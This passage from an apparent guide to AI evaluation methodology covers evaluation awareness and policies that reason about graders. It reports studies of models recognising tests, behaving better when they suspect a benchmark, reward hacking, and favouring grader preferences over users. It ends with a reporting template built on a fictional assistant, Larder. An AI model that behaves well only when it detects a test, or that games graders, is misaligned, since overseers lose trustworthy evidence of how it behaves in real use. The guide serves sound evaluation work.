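An audit's value also depends on the auditors' access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is due to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab takes no payment and can say publicly what access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Anyone who cites an audit like this should report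 its terms alongside its findings.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. It threatens the validity of every test described so far, because a policy that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in three ways. First, they showed GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Second, they looked for unprompted statements in the model's written reasoning that it was being tested. GPT-5.2 stated that it was in an alignment test in 27% of runs on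 tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals), but in 0.018% of real conversations. Third, they looked for reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator might like.

Checking a model's reasoning for signs like these may be getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in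 two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 can be meaningless if the policy can detect tests. Suppose it detects 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time when it doesn't detect a test. Only about 30 of the 3,000 tests would measure its ordinary behaviour, and it would pass all 30 55% of the time. If it also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in use is 1.9%, or 19 times the limit.

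Recognising a test doesn't always change an agent's behaviour, though, and any change can be for better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied OpenAI agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence might work around a restriction it would normally follow.

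In a small experiment on Anthropic's models, the newer model cheated less when told that its task was part of a benchmark, which is the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative". The result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hints at what the test is for as well as revealing that it is a test.

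Evaluators can test for this by running the same prompts with and without such a line and reporting both scores. They can also ask a model to tell test transcripts apart from deployment transcripts. If it can do this easily, the tests need to be more like deployment. How often the policy mentions a test in its reasoning is weaker evidence, because the policy may recognise a test without mentioning it.

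### Policies that reason about the grader

A policy may also infer the grader's preferences. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, studied this with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises the finding that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

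Reasoning about oversight is already common in tests. Williams and colleagues found it in 62% of GPT-5.2's runs on tests for scheming and 76% of its runs on tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They found such reasoning 0.12% of the time in real conversations.

A good score is weaker evidence that a policy optimizes for serving users if the policy can tell what the grader wants, because a policy that optimizes only for high grades would then score well too. Suppose an evaluator thinks the two kinds of policy are equally likely. If the first kind passes a test 95% of the time and the second kind 50%, a pass raises the probability of the first kind from 50% to 66%. If the second kind can tell what the grader wants and also passes 95% of the time, the probability stays at 50%, however many tests of this sort the policy passes.

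Preference test results are especially likely to differ from performance in deployment, because the tests measure what a judge likes. A policy that can predict the judge's taste will have a high win rate whether or not it would serve users well when nobody is grading.

Developers can further weaken the evidence by using test results to guide training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticises a system card (a developer's report on a new model) that describes doing this by running the same tests on many snapshots of a model. If the developer keeps training until the model passes most of the tests, those passes are no longer clear evidence of alignment.

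A policy can score well without tailoring its answers to the grader. Evaluators can check for tailoring by writing tests in which the user's instructions conflict with what the grader appears to reward, or by changing only the description of the grader. If the policy's answer changes to match the description, its score mostly reflects its skill at pleasing graders.

### A reporting template

In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to share evidence that their results are valid, including how they checked for reward hacking and for refusals that hide a model's abilities. A report on preference evidence needs the same care at every step, from stating the claim to using it.

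The example below uses Larder, a fictional cooking assistant. Its developer trained it starting from the service's current assistant, so the current assistant is both the reference model and the baseline.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | UK adults who use the service prefer Larder's cooking answers to the current assistant's |
| People | UK users who labelled none of the training data. Each judged one comparison without knowing which system wrote which answer |
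| Data split | 1,000 held-out pairs, one per conversation. No conversation, near-duplicate or annotator also appears in training |
| Reward model's accuracy | 72% (95% interval 69–75%). Two people agree 73% of the time, so the ceiling is between 73% and 84% |
| Win rate | 612 wins, 144 ties and 444 losses on 1,200 new prompts, or 57% with ties as half a win (54–60%) |
| Result after optimisation | 52%, 56%, 59%, 57% and 50% at five stages of training, with 500 prompts each. The developer chose the third stage, then measured the 57% win rate above on new prompts |
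| Worst shifted group | Food safety, which is 2% of use: 49% win rate on 400 prompts (44–54%) |
| Absolute safety tests | Food scientists found no dangerous answers to 3,000 real food-safety questions, which puts the limit at 1 in 1,000. When 500 other prompts stated a cooking myth, Larder agreed with 45 and the current assistant with 25 |
| Test recognition | A model asked to spot tests flagged 7% of the food-safety transcripts and 6% of real conversations |
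| Deployment check | Forecast from 100,000 replays: 1 dangerous answer per 100,000. Found in the first month: 3 in 200,000, all about food safety. In a blind trial, users preferred Larder in 55% of 2,000 comparisons (53–57%) |

On the day of release, the last row would contain only the forecast, and the developer would add the rest later.

The three dangerous answers are consistent with the clean safety test. Food safety makes up 2% of use, so about 4,000 of the 200,000 answers were on that topic, and the failure rate among them is about 0.075%. A policy with that rate would answer 3,000 such questions without a failure about one time in ten.

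This evidence supports the following statement:

> UK users of the service prefer Larder's cooking answers to the current assistant's slightly more often than not, both in tests (57%) and in live use (55%). They show no clear preference on food safety, where we found three dangerous answers in the first month. Larder also agrees with mistaken users more often than the current assistant does.

A less careful developer might write this instead:

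> Larder is 72% aligned with human values. People prefer it, it never gives dangerous advice, and its success with real users shows that it can safely control kitchen appliances.

| Phrase | Why the evidence doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| "72% aligned" | This is the reward model's accuracy on existing pairs, and doesn't measure Larder |
| "with human values" | People compared answers about cooking, which reveals little about their values |
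| "People prefer it" | Only UK users of one service took part, the preference was slight, and there was no clear preference on food safety |
| "never gives dangerous advice" | No failures in 3,000 tests allows a rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, and three dangerous answers appeared in use |
| "can safely control kitchen appliances" | Larder only answered questions, and nobody tested it with tools |
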